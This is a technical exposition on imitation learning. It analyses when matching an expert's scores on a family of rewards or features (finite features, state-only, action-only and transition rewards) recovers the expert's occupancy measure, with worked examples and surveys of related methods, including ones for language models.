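One reward in such a family equals 1 on every state-action pair the expert uses and 0 elsewhere, so a learner that matches the expert's score of 1 uses only those pairs. Each of the remaining d rewards is the indicator of a single pair, and they cover all but one of the expert's actions in each visited state. These d rewards separate the policies that use only the expert's pairs.

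Fewer rewards are not enough. The vectors in K that are zero wherever ρᴱ is zero form a space of dimension d, so separating them takes at least d rewards. Suppose F has only d rewards and separates them. Since d is less than the dimension of K, some policy uses a state-action pair that the expert never uses. Let x be that policy's occupancy measure minus the expert's. Some y in the d-dimensional space has the same scores as x, so x − y violates the condition for pinning down the expert.

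With 100 states and four actions, a family needs at least 300 rewards to separate all pairs of policies. To pin down a single expert, one reward is enough if the expert is deterministic, and 11 are enough if the expert visits every state and randomizes between two actions in ten of them.

### Does the class need the expert's true cost?

These results show that including the expert's true cost in a restricted cost class is neither necessary nor sufficient to guarantee imitation. Ho and Ermon's remark that such a class gives no guarantee unless it contains the true cost is still right as a warning to a designer who knows nothing else about the expert.

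The expert's true reward need not be in the class, but the class must contain some reward for which the expert is the unique optimum. Suppose the expert, who stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, is maximising a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 otherwise. No state-only reward equals this one, even after rescaling and adding a shaping reward. Matching the expert's score on the state-1 reward still forces the same occupancy measure.

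Including the true cost is not always enough either, since other policies may be optimal for it too. Suppose the true reward is −1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise. "Always switch" is optimal, with a score of 0, but the policy that stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 is also optimal, and it spends 95% of its discounted time in state 1.

Syed and colleagues, whom Ho and Ermon cite on this point, assumed throughout that the true reward lies in the class. Their driving experiment shows that, even then, a learner can match the expert's return on the true reward without matching its occupancy measure. One expert drove at top speed, which is optimal for the speed reward, but often hit other cars and left the road. Two learning algorithms matched its return of 10 on speed. On rewards that mixed speed, collisions and leaving the road with random weights, the learners averaged 9.83 and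 8.84, against the expert's 8.25. Because these averages differ from the expert's, neither learner had the expert's occupancy measure.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of all rewards that make a given expert optimal. It proves that for rewards in the relative interior of this set, meaning away from its edges, the optimal occupancy measures are exactly those in the smallest face of the polytope that contains the expert's occupancy measure. For a deterministic expert that face is a single point, so such ties occur only at the edges of the set, and a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. Hand-written rewards are more likely to produce ties because they often ignore most of what the agent does, as the speed reward does.

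Ho and Ermon's remark is easier to defend when the entropy term in their procedure is included, because that term leaves only one optimum for each reward. If the expert is that optimum for its true reward, any other occupancy measure with the same score on that reward has lower entropy. A learner therefore recovers the expert if it matches the expert's scores on a class containing the true reward and picks the match with the highest entropy. Under this rule, even a constant reward, which gives every policy the same score, is enough to recover the uniformly random expert.

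### Choosing rewards before seeing the expert

Writing down e for the single-reward construction requires knowing the expert's action in every state it visits, and a designer who knew that would have no need to imitate anyone. This is a sound objection when someone must fix the test family in advance. It has less force when the learner has demonstrations, because they reveal the reward.

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a method that gives a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the expert's recorded data and 0 for all others, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning once. The theory concerns long-run average reward instead of discounted reward, but the geometry is similar. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the corners again correspond to deterministic policies, provided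 every policy settles into a single recurring set of states. Ciosek proves that with enough data from a deterministic expert, the learner's distribution over state-action pairs comes as close to the expert's as desired, with high probability.

With 100 states, a mixing time of 5 steps (roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the expert's behaviour) and a permitted error of 0.1, the guarantee requires a billion recorded steps. Far less data was enough in experiments on four simulated walking robots, where Ciosek replaced the 0/1 reward with one that falls with distance from the nearest demonstrated pair. This version was competitive with the best alternatives, including Ho and Ermon's, but the proof doesn't cover it.

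The expert must be deterministic. If it takes both actions in some state, the reward built from its data is 1 for either action, so a learner that always picks the same one still gets the maximum reward. Ciosek notes that no method that optimizes a single fixed reward can avoid this, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

A designer who knows only that the expert is deterministic can sometimes pin it down with a family fixed in advance that is smaller than a separating one. Suppose an agent always starts at a fork, goes left or right into one of two rooms, and stays there, choosing up or down at each step. With γ = 0.9, the rooms receive 0.9 of the total occupancy. One reward gives 1 for up and −1 for down in the left room and 0 elsewhere, and a second does the same for the right room. An expert who goes left and always chooses up scores 0.9 and 0, which no other occupancy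 measure can match, and the same argument covers the other deterministic experts. But the two rewards do not separate all policies, since K has dimension 3 here. For example, a policy that goes left and then chooses up or down by a fair coin scores 0 on both rewards, and so does one that goes right and then flips the coin. If the expert may randomise in every state, only a separating family guarantees that matching its scores means matching its occupancy measure.

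## Finite feature sets

Designers often use all weighted sums of a few features f₁, …, f_d as the test family, where each feature is a function of state and action. Since only the span of a family matters, two policies match on the whole infinite family exactly when they have the same score, or feature average, on each of the d features.

### The rank condition

Let k = |S|(|A| − 1) be the dimension of the difference space K, and let x₁, …, x_k be a basis of K. Let M be the d × k matrix whose (i, j) entry is Σₛ,ₐ fᵢ(s,a) xⱼ(s,a). If the occupancy measures of two policies differ by c₁x₁ + … + c_k x_k, their feature averages differ by the vector Mc, so the averages match exactly when Mc = 0. If every state is reachable, the features separate all policies exactly when c = 0 is the only solution, which means that M has rank k. Since M has d rows, its rank is at most d, so fewer than k features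 never separate all policies.

A list of k features can also give M a rank below k. The rank of M equals the dimension of the features' span minus the dimension of the shaping rewards within that span. Adding a constant feature therefore doesn't raise the rank, and neither does adding a feature that differs from an existing one only by a shaping reward. The same is true of a feature that ranks all policies in the same order as an existing one, since Skalse and Abate prove that two such features differ only by a positive scale factor and a shaping reward.

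In the running example k = 2, so a single feature always fails. The feature "in state 1" has the value 9(q − p) on a member (9q − 10p, p, 9p − 10q, q) of K, and it does not distinguish "always stay" from "always switch". The indicator of switching in state 1 has the value p, and it does not distinguish "always stay" from "stay in 1, switch in 2", since both score 0 on it. With both features, M has the rows (−9, 9) and (1, 0). Its determinant is −9, so its rank is 2 and the pair separates.

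Neither feature mentions what the agent does in state 2, but the flow constraints supply that information. Suppose a policy averages u on "in state 1" and w on "switch in state 1". Then ρ(1,switch) = w and ρ(1,stay) = u − w, and the flow constraint for state 1 becomes

u = 0.05 + 0.9 [u − w + ρ(2,switch)].

Solving it gives ρ(2,switch) = w + (u − 0.5)/9, and ρ(2,stay) brings the total to 1. An agent that spends more than half its time in state 1 must switch into that state more often than it switches out, with a difference of (u − 0.5)/9. For the policy that stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, u = 0.95 and w = 0, so ρ(2,switch) = 0.45/9 = 0.05, as in the table of corners.

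### What too few features leave undetected

If M has rank r, the undetected differences, which are the vectors in K orthogonal to every feature, form a space of dimension k − r. Around any occupancy measure without zero entries, the measures with the same feature averages form a slice of the polytope that also has dimension k − r. Each new feature lowers this dimension by at most one.

With 100 states and 4 actions, k = 300. Twenty features have rank at most 20, so they leave at least 280 dimensions undetected, and policies in the same slice can behave very differently. For example, if the expert chooses uniformly at random in every state, some policy has the same 20 feature averages but randomises in at most 20 of the 100 states. A corner of the slice gives such a policy. At a corner, the number of positive entries of ρ is at most the number of visited states plus 20. If there were more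 positive entries than equations, some non-zero change to those entries would preserve all the equations, and ρ could move both ways along it, so ρ would not be a corner. Every visited state has at least one positive entry, so at most 20 are left for second, third or fourth actions.

Features often fail to determine the occupancy measure because they merge states. For example, an agent might start in a uniformly random cell of a 10 × 10 grid and move up, down, left or right, staying put if it hits a wall. The features record only the agent's row and its action, which gives 40 indicators. One policy always moves up in the left half of the grid and down in the right half, and another does the reverse. Under each policy, the agent moves up in five columns and down in the other five, so all 40 feature averages agree, even though the two policies never choose the same action in the same cell.

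The rank in this case is 30. The next row depends only on the current row and the action, so the rows form their own decision process with 10 states and 4 actions, and its difference space has dimension 10 × 3 = 30. The other ten dimensions of the features' span are shaping rewards whose potentials depend only on the row. This leaves 270 dimensions undetected. Adding the 40 indicators for column and action would distinguish the two policies just described but raise the rank only to 57. The 80 features would span 76 dimensions, of which 19 are shaping rewards, and 243 dimensions would remain undetected.

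Merging states doesn't always hide differences. Suppose there are three equally likely starting states and two actions, a and b. In state 2, a leads to state 1 and b stays put, while in state 3 both actions stay put. The features are the indicators of the two actions in state 1 and of the two actions in the merged group of states 2 and 3. If a vector x in K is zero on all four features, its entries in state 1 are zero and its entries in state 3 are the negatives of those in state 2. If γ > 0, the flow equation for state 1 becomes 0 = γ x(2,a), so x(2,a) = 0, and the equation for state 2 reduces to x(2,b) = γ x(2,b). So x is zero and the features separate. They do so because they record how often the agent visits state 1, from which we can work out how often it took a in state 2 and not in state 3.

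### Random features

If a designer draws every value of every feature independently from a normal distribution, then k features separate with probability 1.

Before the first draw, the undetected space is all of K. While it contains a non-zero vector x, each draw lowers its dimension by one unless the new feature is orthogonal to the whole space. Such a feature would have to be orthogonal to x. The rewards orthogonal to x form a space with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards, and a normal draw lands in it with probability 0. So with probability 1, only the zero vector is left after k draws. By the same reasoning, 20 random features in the environment with 100 states leave exactly 280 dimensions undetected, the fewest possible.

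The argument works for any fixed K, so the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it does require a continuous distribution. If fair coin flips set each value to 0 or 1 in the running example, the two features are identical with probability 1/16. The rank condition concerns only exact matches. Even when the features meet it, small errors in the averages can lead to large errors in the occupancy measure.

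### Equal return without equal behaviour

Most designers use far fewer than k features. Matching the expert's discounted totals on a short list of features is enough to match its return if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, possibly plus a shaping reward. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on an approximate version of this result, given in a lecture from McGill University (2024). If the gaps in discounted feature totals add up to at most ε and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the returns differ by at most ε.

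If all states are reachable, the guarantee fails for every other reward. Any such reward gives some undetected vector a non-zero score, so moving the uniformly random policy's occupancy measure slightly along that vector changes the return but not the feature averages. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 features, the covered rewards span at most 120 of the 400 dimensions, 100 from shaping rewards and up to 20 from the features. In the running example, "always stay" and "always switch" match on the feature "in state 1", but if the true reward is 1 for staying, their returns are 10 and 0.

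Matching a short list of features also takes less data. According to a lecture from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features and does not depend on the size of the state space. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs, so their estimated occupancy is exactly zero. Without a short feature list, a learner that matched the estimate exactly would have to avoid all those pairs, only because the expert's recordings were short. There would also be one constraint per state-action pair, which is intractable in a large environment. By contrast, Ho and Ermon report that earlier work with linear feature classes trained large neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions.

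These algorithms can stop before the learner's behavior matches the expert's. In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a reward on which the expert beats every policy found so far, then trains a new policy on it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's policies. The classifier can use only the d feature averages, so once a policy matches them, no reward in the class can reveal any remaining differences.

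*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes choosing the most random behaviour that matches the expert's feature averages. The guarantee on return still holds, but the resulting behaviour can differ from the expert's. For example, if the expert always stays and the only feature is "in state 1", the most random match is the policy that stays or switches with equal probability at every step.

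Another option is to learn the features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, note that a designer without expert knowledge generally can't ensure that hand-written features cover the expert's reward. Their method trains features to distinguish a diverse set of behaviours while adjusting the learner's policy to reduce the squared gap between its discounted feature totals and the expert's. With one demonstration per task on ten simulated control tasks, its mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of competing methods. This supports their conjecture that learned features can cover the reward well enough, but it is weaker evidence that the learner behaves like the expert.

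### Feature matching in language models

Language models have far more possible actions than any practical list has features. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on contexts, such as programming problems, paired with reference completions. The model generates 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each context in the coding tasks and 4 in translation. A frozen copy of the original model turns each context and completion into an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth. The objective is to match the average embedding of the model's completions to that of the reference completions for every context.

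In the basic version of the method, the model samples four completions per context. A completion's reward is higher the more its embedding resembles the reference completion's and the less it resembles those of the other samples. On average, this reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights proportional to the difference between the average embeddings of the reference and the model's completions. When these averages match, the weights are zero, so the average reward no longer favours any completion, even if the two distributions differ in other ways. Jelassi and colleagues state that matching averages is equivalent to matching the distribution of completions if the features are rich enough, and they hypothesise that their embeddings are close to meeting this condition.

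For a fixed context, generating a completion is a decision problem with one state, where each action is a whole completion. By the rank condition, separating all distributions over N completions takes N − 1 features, because the difference between two distributions is a vector of N numbers that sum to zero. The coding experiments mainly use Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so there are about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ possible completions of 8 tokens. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers models with the same architecture, lists 1,536 activations per layer at this size, so three layers give 4,608 features. This is too few to separate distributions over even a single next token. However varied the reference completions are, some distribution on at most 4,609 completions has exactly the same average embedding as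 they do.

The hypothesis is therefore false for arbitrary distributions, but it may hold in narrower settings, such as when a context has only one possible reference completion. Jelassi and colleagues scale the activations from each layer to length 1, and an average of unit vectors has length 1 only if they are all equal. A model whose average embedding equals the reference embedding must then produce that embedding every time. If no other completion shares it, the model must always produce the reference completion. As with a deterministic expert, features that do not separate all policies can still distinguish this one from every other.

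In the other setting, the features only have to separate the distributions that the model can produce. A network with 1.5 billion parameters can't produce every distribution over 10⁴¹ completions. Matching 4,608 averages on each of about 330,000 contexts imposes more equations than the network has parameters, so the features might separate the distributions it can produce, although counting equations doesn't prove that they do.

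The experiments give indirect evidence. On programming questions, feature matching lowered the feature-matching loss from 0.361 to 0.258, compared with 0.315 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.442 for reinforcement learning on whether the code passed its tests. This loss compares the model's average with a single reference completion, so its lowest possible value is the spread of the reference embeddings. Because that spread is unknown, we can't tell from 0.258 how closely the averages match. Cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the reference tokens low probability, is more informative because only the true distribution minimises it. Feature matching reached a cross-entropy of 0.207 on held-out questions, compared with 0.289 for supervised fine-tuning, which optimises it directly. Even without a cross-entropy term in the objective, feature matching lowered it to about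 0.25.

So the models moved closer to the reference distribution as a whole. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to a rescaling of the features that makes the loss approximate a standard divergence between distributions. But their derivation considers only linear functions of the features, so it gives a lower bound on the divergence, and that bound can be zero even when the distributions differ. Replacing the frozen network with a 7-billion-parameter one, which more than doubles the number of features, gave similar results, and a frozen network with random weights did only modestly worse.

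In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) train diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and then refine them. Their objective compares more than the average features of generated and reference text. It uses a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that acts like an infinite set of features and can detect any difference between two distributions of feature vectors. But they say their results do not establish that a match determines the distribution of whole sequences. The objective treats each feature vector as coming from one randomly chosen token position, so a match determines the distribution of whole sequences only if the vectors encode enough of the surrounding text.

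On grade-school maths problems, the Gaussian kernel gave better accuracy than matching averages for the same amount of computation. The gain was larger for models that work on tokens directly than for those that work on continuous representations. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues also applied the method to models with 16 billion parameters, using 400 training steps that took less than 20 minutes on eight processors. On four maths benchmarks, the number of tokens generated per pass through the network rose by between 10.3% and 16.5%, with similar or higher accuracy. On two coding benchmarks, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.9% and from 79.2% to 83.0%. These gains do not establish whether the sequence distributions match, because two models can have the same accuracy and speed while writing different text.

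## Rewards that ignore actions

Designers often write rewards that depend only on the state, such as a robot's position and speed. The family of all such rewards r(s) is much larger than a short list of features, but it still fails to separate policies in most environments because its scores depend only on which states the agent visits, whatever actions it takes there.

### State-only rewards and state occupancy

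The state occupancy d(s) is the sum of ρ(s,a) over all actions a. A state-only reward r(s) is the same for every action in s, so its score is Σ r(s) d(s). Two policies with equal state occupancies therefore have equal scores on every state-only reward. The converse also holds, because the reward that is 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere has the score d(s).

The actions drop out of adversarial imitation in the same way. Ho and Ermon's practical algorithm trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) gives the discriminator only the states. Its output is then the same for every action in a state, and the policy's action probabilities in that state sum to 1, so the objective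 compares only the two state occupancies. Sun and Ma justify this by assuming that the true reward depends mainly on states. When the demonstrations include some actions, they add a second reward based on those actions.

Counting dimensions shows that state-only rewards never separate all policies if every state is reachable and has at least two actions. The state-only rewards form a space of dimension |S|, and so do the shaping rewards. Both spaces contain the constants, so together they span at most 2|S| − 1 dimensions. The spanning condition requires all |S||A| dimensions, which is at least 2|S|. The undetected differences form a space of dimension at least

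|S||A| − (2|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1.

With 100 states and 4 actions, state-only rewards fail to detect at least 201 of the 300 dimensions of K. The number is higher if some non-constant shaping reward is also state-only. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes in the same way whatever the agent does, because a potential that depends only on the weather gives a shaping reward that doesn't depend on the action.

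In the running example the bound is 1. Suppose an agent starts in each state with probability 1/2 and switches with the same probability p in both. At every step it is then as likely to move from state 1 to state 2 as to move back, so the occupancy of each state stays at 1/2. This holds for every p from 0 to 1, so all these policies, including "always stay" and "always switch", get the same score on every state-only reward. The undetected differences are the multiples of (−1, 1, −1, 1), which form a one-dimensional space, so the bound is exact here.

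For other state occupancies, the earlier formula gives ρ(2,switch) − ρ(1,switch) = (u − 0.5)/9, where u is the occupancy of state 1. So the state occupancy determines the net movement between the states but not how much the agent moves back and forth. If u = 0.725, the difference is 0.025, and ρ(1,switch) can be anything from 0 to 0.25. At u = 0.95, however, ρ(1,switch) must be 0, so a state-only reward uniquely identifies the expert who stays in state 1 and switches in state 2.

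*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and a learner that moves counterclockwise. It describes the two as visiting every state equally often. With discounting, this is exactly true if the starting point is uniformly random, but not if both agents start from the same place. On a ring of 12 cells with γ = 0.9, the first cell clockwise from a shared start has an occupancy of 12.5% for the expert and 4.4% for the learner. With γ = 0.999, the figures are 8.4% and 8.3%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small set of demonstrations.

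### When states have different numbers of actions

The counting argument assumes that every state has at least two actions. If the number of actions varies by state, separation requires N ≤ 2|S| − 1, where N is the total number of state-action pairs. Since each state has at least one action, the whole environment can have at most |S| − 1 actions beyond the first in each state.

Removing "stay" from state 2 of the running example leaves three pairs and one extra action, which is exactly the limit. State-only rewards can now separate different occupancy measures, because staying in state 1 more often raises that state's occupancy. Meeting the limit is not always enough, because if both actions in state 1 led to state 2, no state-only reward could distinguish the two actions.

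When transitions are deterministic, a drawing gives an exact test. Each state has two points, one for departures and one for arrivals. Each state-action pair has a line from the departure point of the state where the agent acts to the arrival point of the state it reaches. If every state is reachable and γ > 0, matching scores on all state-only rewards forces matching state-action occupancy measures exactly when the lines form no closed loop.

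To see why, take a vector x in K that no state-only reward detects. Its entries at each state sum to zero, so by the equations of K its entries on the pairs leading into each state also sum to zero. Choosing such an x amounts to placing a number on each line so that the numbers at every point sum to zero. If there is a loop, alternating +1 and −1 around it gives such a vector. If there is no loop, some point has only one line, and the number on that line must be zero. We can remove that line and repeat the argument until all the numbers are shown to be zero. In the running example, the four lines form a loop, and alternating the signs gives (−1, 1, −1, 1) again. There is also a loop whenever two states can both lead to the same two successors.

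A tree, in which each action leads to its own new state, has no loops. If (s,a) is the only way into s′, the flow constraint for s′ is

d(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ ρ(s,a),

so the occupancy of s′ determines how often the agent took action a in s. The end states of the tree can have a single action that stays put forever. That action adds no loop, because it is the only line at its departure point.

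Language models generate text this way. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is appended to form the next state. An end-of-sequence token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. All responses can share this final state without creating a loop, because each prefix has only one end token. The end token's frequency at a prefix is the prefix's frequency minus the frequencies of the other tokens chosen there.

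*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) expresses token-by-token imitation as matching the occupancy of prefix-token pairs. If response length is limited, so that the number of prefixes is finite, matching the occupancy of prefixes alone is equivalent. For example, if a model's responses begin with "the" in 20% of runs and with "the cat" in 5%, it chooses "cat" after an opening "the" a quarter of the time. A reward on prefixes is therefore in effect a reward for the last token. However, the family must be able to reward each prefix separately. Rewards that depend only on the last few tokens merge many prefixes and can lose the information needed to recover these probabilities.

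### Action-only and additive rewards

The same counting works for rewards u(a) that depend only on the action. Matching on all of them means matching the total frequency of each action across all states. These rewards span |A| dimensions and share the constants with the shaping rewards, so the undetected space has dimension at least

|S||A| − (|S| + |A| − 1) = (|S| − 1)(|A| − 1).

This is positive whenever there are at least two states and two actions, so action-only rewards never separate policies in such an environment if every state is reachable. The rewards for staying and for switching, which failed to separate policies in the running example, are action-only.

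An additive reward has the form r(s) + u(a). Designers of robot tasks often use this form, rewarding speed and subtracting a cost for effort. Such rewards span |S| + |A| − 1 dimensions, and adding the shaping rewards gives at most 2|S| + |A| − 2. The undetected space therefore has dimension at least (|S| − 1)(|A| − 2), so additive rewards fail whenever there are at least two states and three actions and every state is reachable. With 100 states and 4 actions, adding all the action-only rewards to the state-only ones detects at most three more dimensions:

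| Family | Fewest undetected dimensions | 100 states, 4 actions (out of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| State-only, r(s) | \|S\|(\|A\| − 2) + 1 | 201 |
| Action-only, u(a) | (\|S\| − 1)(\|A\| − 1) | 297 |
| Additive, r(s) + u(a) | (\|S\| − 1)(\|A\| − 2) | 198 |

With two actions, the bound for additive rewards is zero, and the transition probabilities determine whether these rewards separate occupancy measures. In the running example, they do. An undetected change would have to raise switching by the same amount in both states to keep the state occupancy fixed. It would also have to leave total switching unchanged, so the change must be zero. If state 1 has occupancy u and the agent switches with total frequency v, then ρ(1,switch) = v/2 − (u − 0.5)/18.

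This success depends on how the designer names the actions, because an additive reward adds the same amount for an action in every state. Suppose the actions are "go to 1" and "go to 2" instead of stay and switch. The agent has the same choices in each state, but additive rewards no longer separate all occupancy measures. By the flow constraint for state 1, u equals 0.05 plus 0.9 times the total frequency of "go to 1", so a reward for that action adds nothing to the state-only rewards. The agent that always stays and the agent that always moves each choose "go to 1" half the time, so they match on every additive reward.

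### A game in which matching states is not enough

Policies that match on states can have very different returns when the true reward depends on actions. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove this for Markov games, which extend Markov decision processes to several players, each with its own actions and rewards. The players' policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap is the most any one player can gain from such a change.

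Their Lemma 1 uses a game with two players who receive the same rewards. It has three states, each equally likely at the start, and each player has two actions. In the expert equilibrium, both players always choose their first action. In the learned policy, the second player always chooses its second action. Each state has an occupancy of one third under both policies, so every state is visited and the state occupancies match. But the players' actions always differ under the learned policy, which earns them −1 at every step, for a return of −1/(1 − γ). The expert pair's rewards average 2/3 per step, for a return of (2/3)/(1 − γ).

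The second player can recover the whole difference by returning to its first action, so the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this bound is about 16.7, and the largest possible gap with rewards between −1 and 1 is 20.

The failure arises because the reward depends on the actions. It doesn't depend on strategic behaviour, since a single agent controlling both players would lose the same return. Matching the state-action occupancy measure would have prevented the failure, because that measure determines the policy in every visited state.

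Bergerault and colleagues conclude that methods based on state occupancy cannot guarantee an equilibrium in general games. They name the single-agent method from *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues assume that the true cost depends only on the state, which rules out rewards like those in the game. Under that assumption, an exact match of state distributions gives the learner the expert's expected cost. They say it is straightforward to extend the method to costs that also depend on actions, but this would require demonstrations that include the actions.

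### Why imitation from states is still useful

Many demonstrations contain no actions. Sun and Ma point out that a camera can record how a person's body moves while lifting a cup, but not the forces and torques at the joints. Even known actions may be of no use to a learner with a different body, and states are often all that the learner and the expert have in common. Burnwal and colleagues add that even two robots of the same make can respond differently to the same command because of a mechanical fault, a low battery or a heavier load.

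Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced SMODICE, a method for this setting, in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*. The learner cannot try actions in the environment, but it has the expert's states and a separate set of recorded state-action pairs of unknown quality. Let dᴱ and dᴼ be the state occupancies of the expert and the recorded data, and let ρᴼ be the recorded data's state-action occupancy.

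SMODICE first trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the recorded ones, and uses it to estimate the reward R(s) = log(dᴱ(s)/dᴼ(s)). This reward is high in states that the expert visits more often than the recorded data do. The method then looks for the occupancy measure ρ that maximises

Σ ρ(s,a) R(s) − D(ρ, ρᴼ)

subject to the flow constraints, where D measures how far ρ is from the recorded data. As in Ho and Ermon's proof, putting a price on each constraint turns this into an easier problem, here that of fitting one number per state. The solution gives a weight ρ(s,a)/ρᴼ(s,a) for each recorded pair, and the learner copies the recorded actions with those weights. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the objective with its sign reversed is an upper bound on the divergence between the learner's and the expert's state occupancies.

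When many policies have the expert's state occupancy, the term D also selects the one closest to the recorded data. In the running example, suppose the expert always stays and a uniformly random policy produced the recorded data. Both policies have a state occupancy of one half in each state, so R is zero everywhere and the best ρ is ρᴼ itself. Even with unlimited data, SMODICE would match the expert's state occupancy but learn the random policy, which switches half the time.

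SMODICE nevertheless did well in experiments. Ma and colleagues gave it one expert demonstration per task, with the actions removed. For four simulated walking robots, the recorded data contained at most 200 expert runs mixed with about a million steps of random behaviour. SMODICE reached or nearly reached the expert's return on all four, about as well as a similar method that used the expert's actions. It also learned stably in a maze and a simulated kitchen, although two other state-only methods did better in the maze.

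Further tests used experts whose bodies differed from the learner's. SMODICE learned an expert-level policy for a normal four-legged robot from an expert with shortened front legs. In the maze, the expert was a moving point, so the classifier compared only horizontal position. All three state-only methods did worse than with a four-legged expert, but SMODICE's performance dropped the least. SMODICE could also learn from examples of finished tasks, such as an opened microwave, by treating them as the states of an imaginary expert that jumps straight to the goal.

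These results are about return, not whether the learner takes the expert's actions. The two are more closely related in robotics than the counting argument suggests, because a robot's state usually includes its velocity. If the state records the direction of travel, the clockwise and counterclockwise agents are never in the same state. Adding the agent's last action to the state in the running example would have a similar effect, since the state occupancy would then show how often the agent reached each state by staying and how often by switching. A penalty for effort could still go undetected if two different efforts produced the same movement.

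Wu and colleagues' method, SMILING, also matches only state distributions, but the learner can try out actions in the environment. On tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk, sit and crawl, it outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions and so had more information about the expert.

SMODICE is less reliable when the recorded data barely cover the states the expert visits, because the ratio dᴱ(s)/dᴼ(s) becomes very large or undefined. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) addresses this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one state occupancy into the other. This method includes SMODICE as a special case and does not require the recorded data to cover the expert's states, but it still matches state occupancies, so it misses the same differences in actions. *Imitation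 from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) avoids the ratio by rewarding closeness to the expert in a learned representation of short state sequences. Its method matched or beat earlier ones on a range of simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

A sequence of states contains information that single states lack. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) explains its method in terms of state occupancy, but its experiments, which include a simulated humanoid with 152 muscles, compare pairs of successive states.

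## Rewards on transitions between states

A recording without actions still shows the order in which the expert visited the states. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) uses this order by making the cost depend on a state and its successor instead of a state and an action. A transition reward r(s,s′) gives the agent the same reward for moving from s to s′, whatever action caused the move. State-only rewards are a special case, so matching the expert's scores on all transition rewards also means matching them on all state-only rewards.

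### State-pair occupancy

The state-pair occupancy of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it moves from s to s′:

σ(s,s′) = Σₐ ρ(s,a) P(s′ | s,a).

An agent that takes action a in s earns r(s,s′) with probability P(s′ | s,a), so its score on r is the sum of σ(s,s′) r(s,s′) over all pairs of states. Two policies with the same state-pair occupancy σ therefore get the same score on every transition reward. The converse also holds, because a reward of 1 for the transition from s to s′ and 0 for all others gives a score of σ(s,s′).

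Summing σ(s,s′) over s′ gives the state occupancy of s. Dividing σ(s,s′) by that occupancy gives Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′ | s,a), the probability that an agent in s moves next to s′. These probabilities define the Markov chain that the policy induces, so two policies with the same state-pair occupancy induce the same chain on the states they visit. Since they also share a start distribution, they produce every sequence of states with the same probability. They would therefore also score the same on any reward that depends on three or more successive states.

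In *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a model to a target process by reducing the bisimulation metric between them, an existing distance that compares how two processes move over time. They prefer it to a distance between state occupancies because policies with the same state occupancy can behave very differently. For exact matches in a shared environment, comparing state pairs already removes that problem.

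### The condition at each state

If every state is reachable, the transition rewards separate occupancy measures if and only if, at each state s, the next-state distributions P(· | s,a) of the available actions are linearly independent. This means that a weighted sum of these distributions is zero only when all the weights are zero.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, let x be the difference between the occupancy measures of two policies with the same state-pair occupancy. Then, for all s and s′,

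Σₐ x(s,a) P(s′ | s,a) = 0.

For a fixed s, this is a weighted sum of next-state distributions with weights x(s,a). Linear independence makes all the weights zero, so the occupancy measures are equal. This half of the proof does not need reachability.

To show necessity, suppose that in some state s a weighted sum with weights c(a), not all zero, is zero. Let x(s,a) = c(a), and let x be zero in every other state. Then x satisfies the equation above. Any vector that satisfies that equation also satisfies the flow constraints with the start distribution removed, because summing the equation over s′ gives Σₐ x(s,a) = 0, and summing it over s shows that the total flow into each s′ is zero. Both sides of each flow constraint are therefore zero, so x lies in K. Adding a small multiple of x to the uniformly random policy's occupancy measure gives the occupancy measure of another policy with the same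 state-pair occupancy.

So the flow constraints can't supply the missing information here, although they did for some short feature lists and for trees. The spanning condition gives the same answer, because every shaping reward φ(s) − γφ(s′) is already a transition reward and adds nothing to the family.

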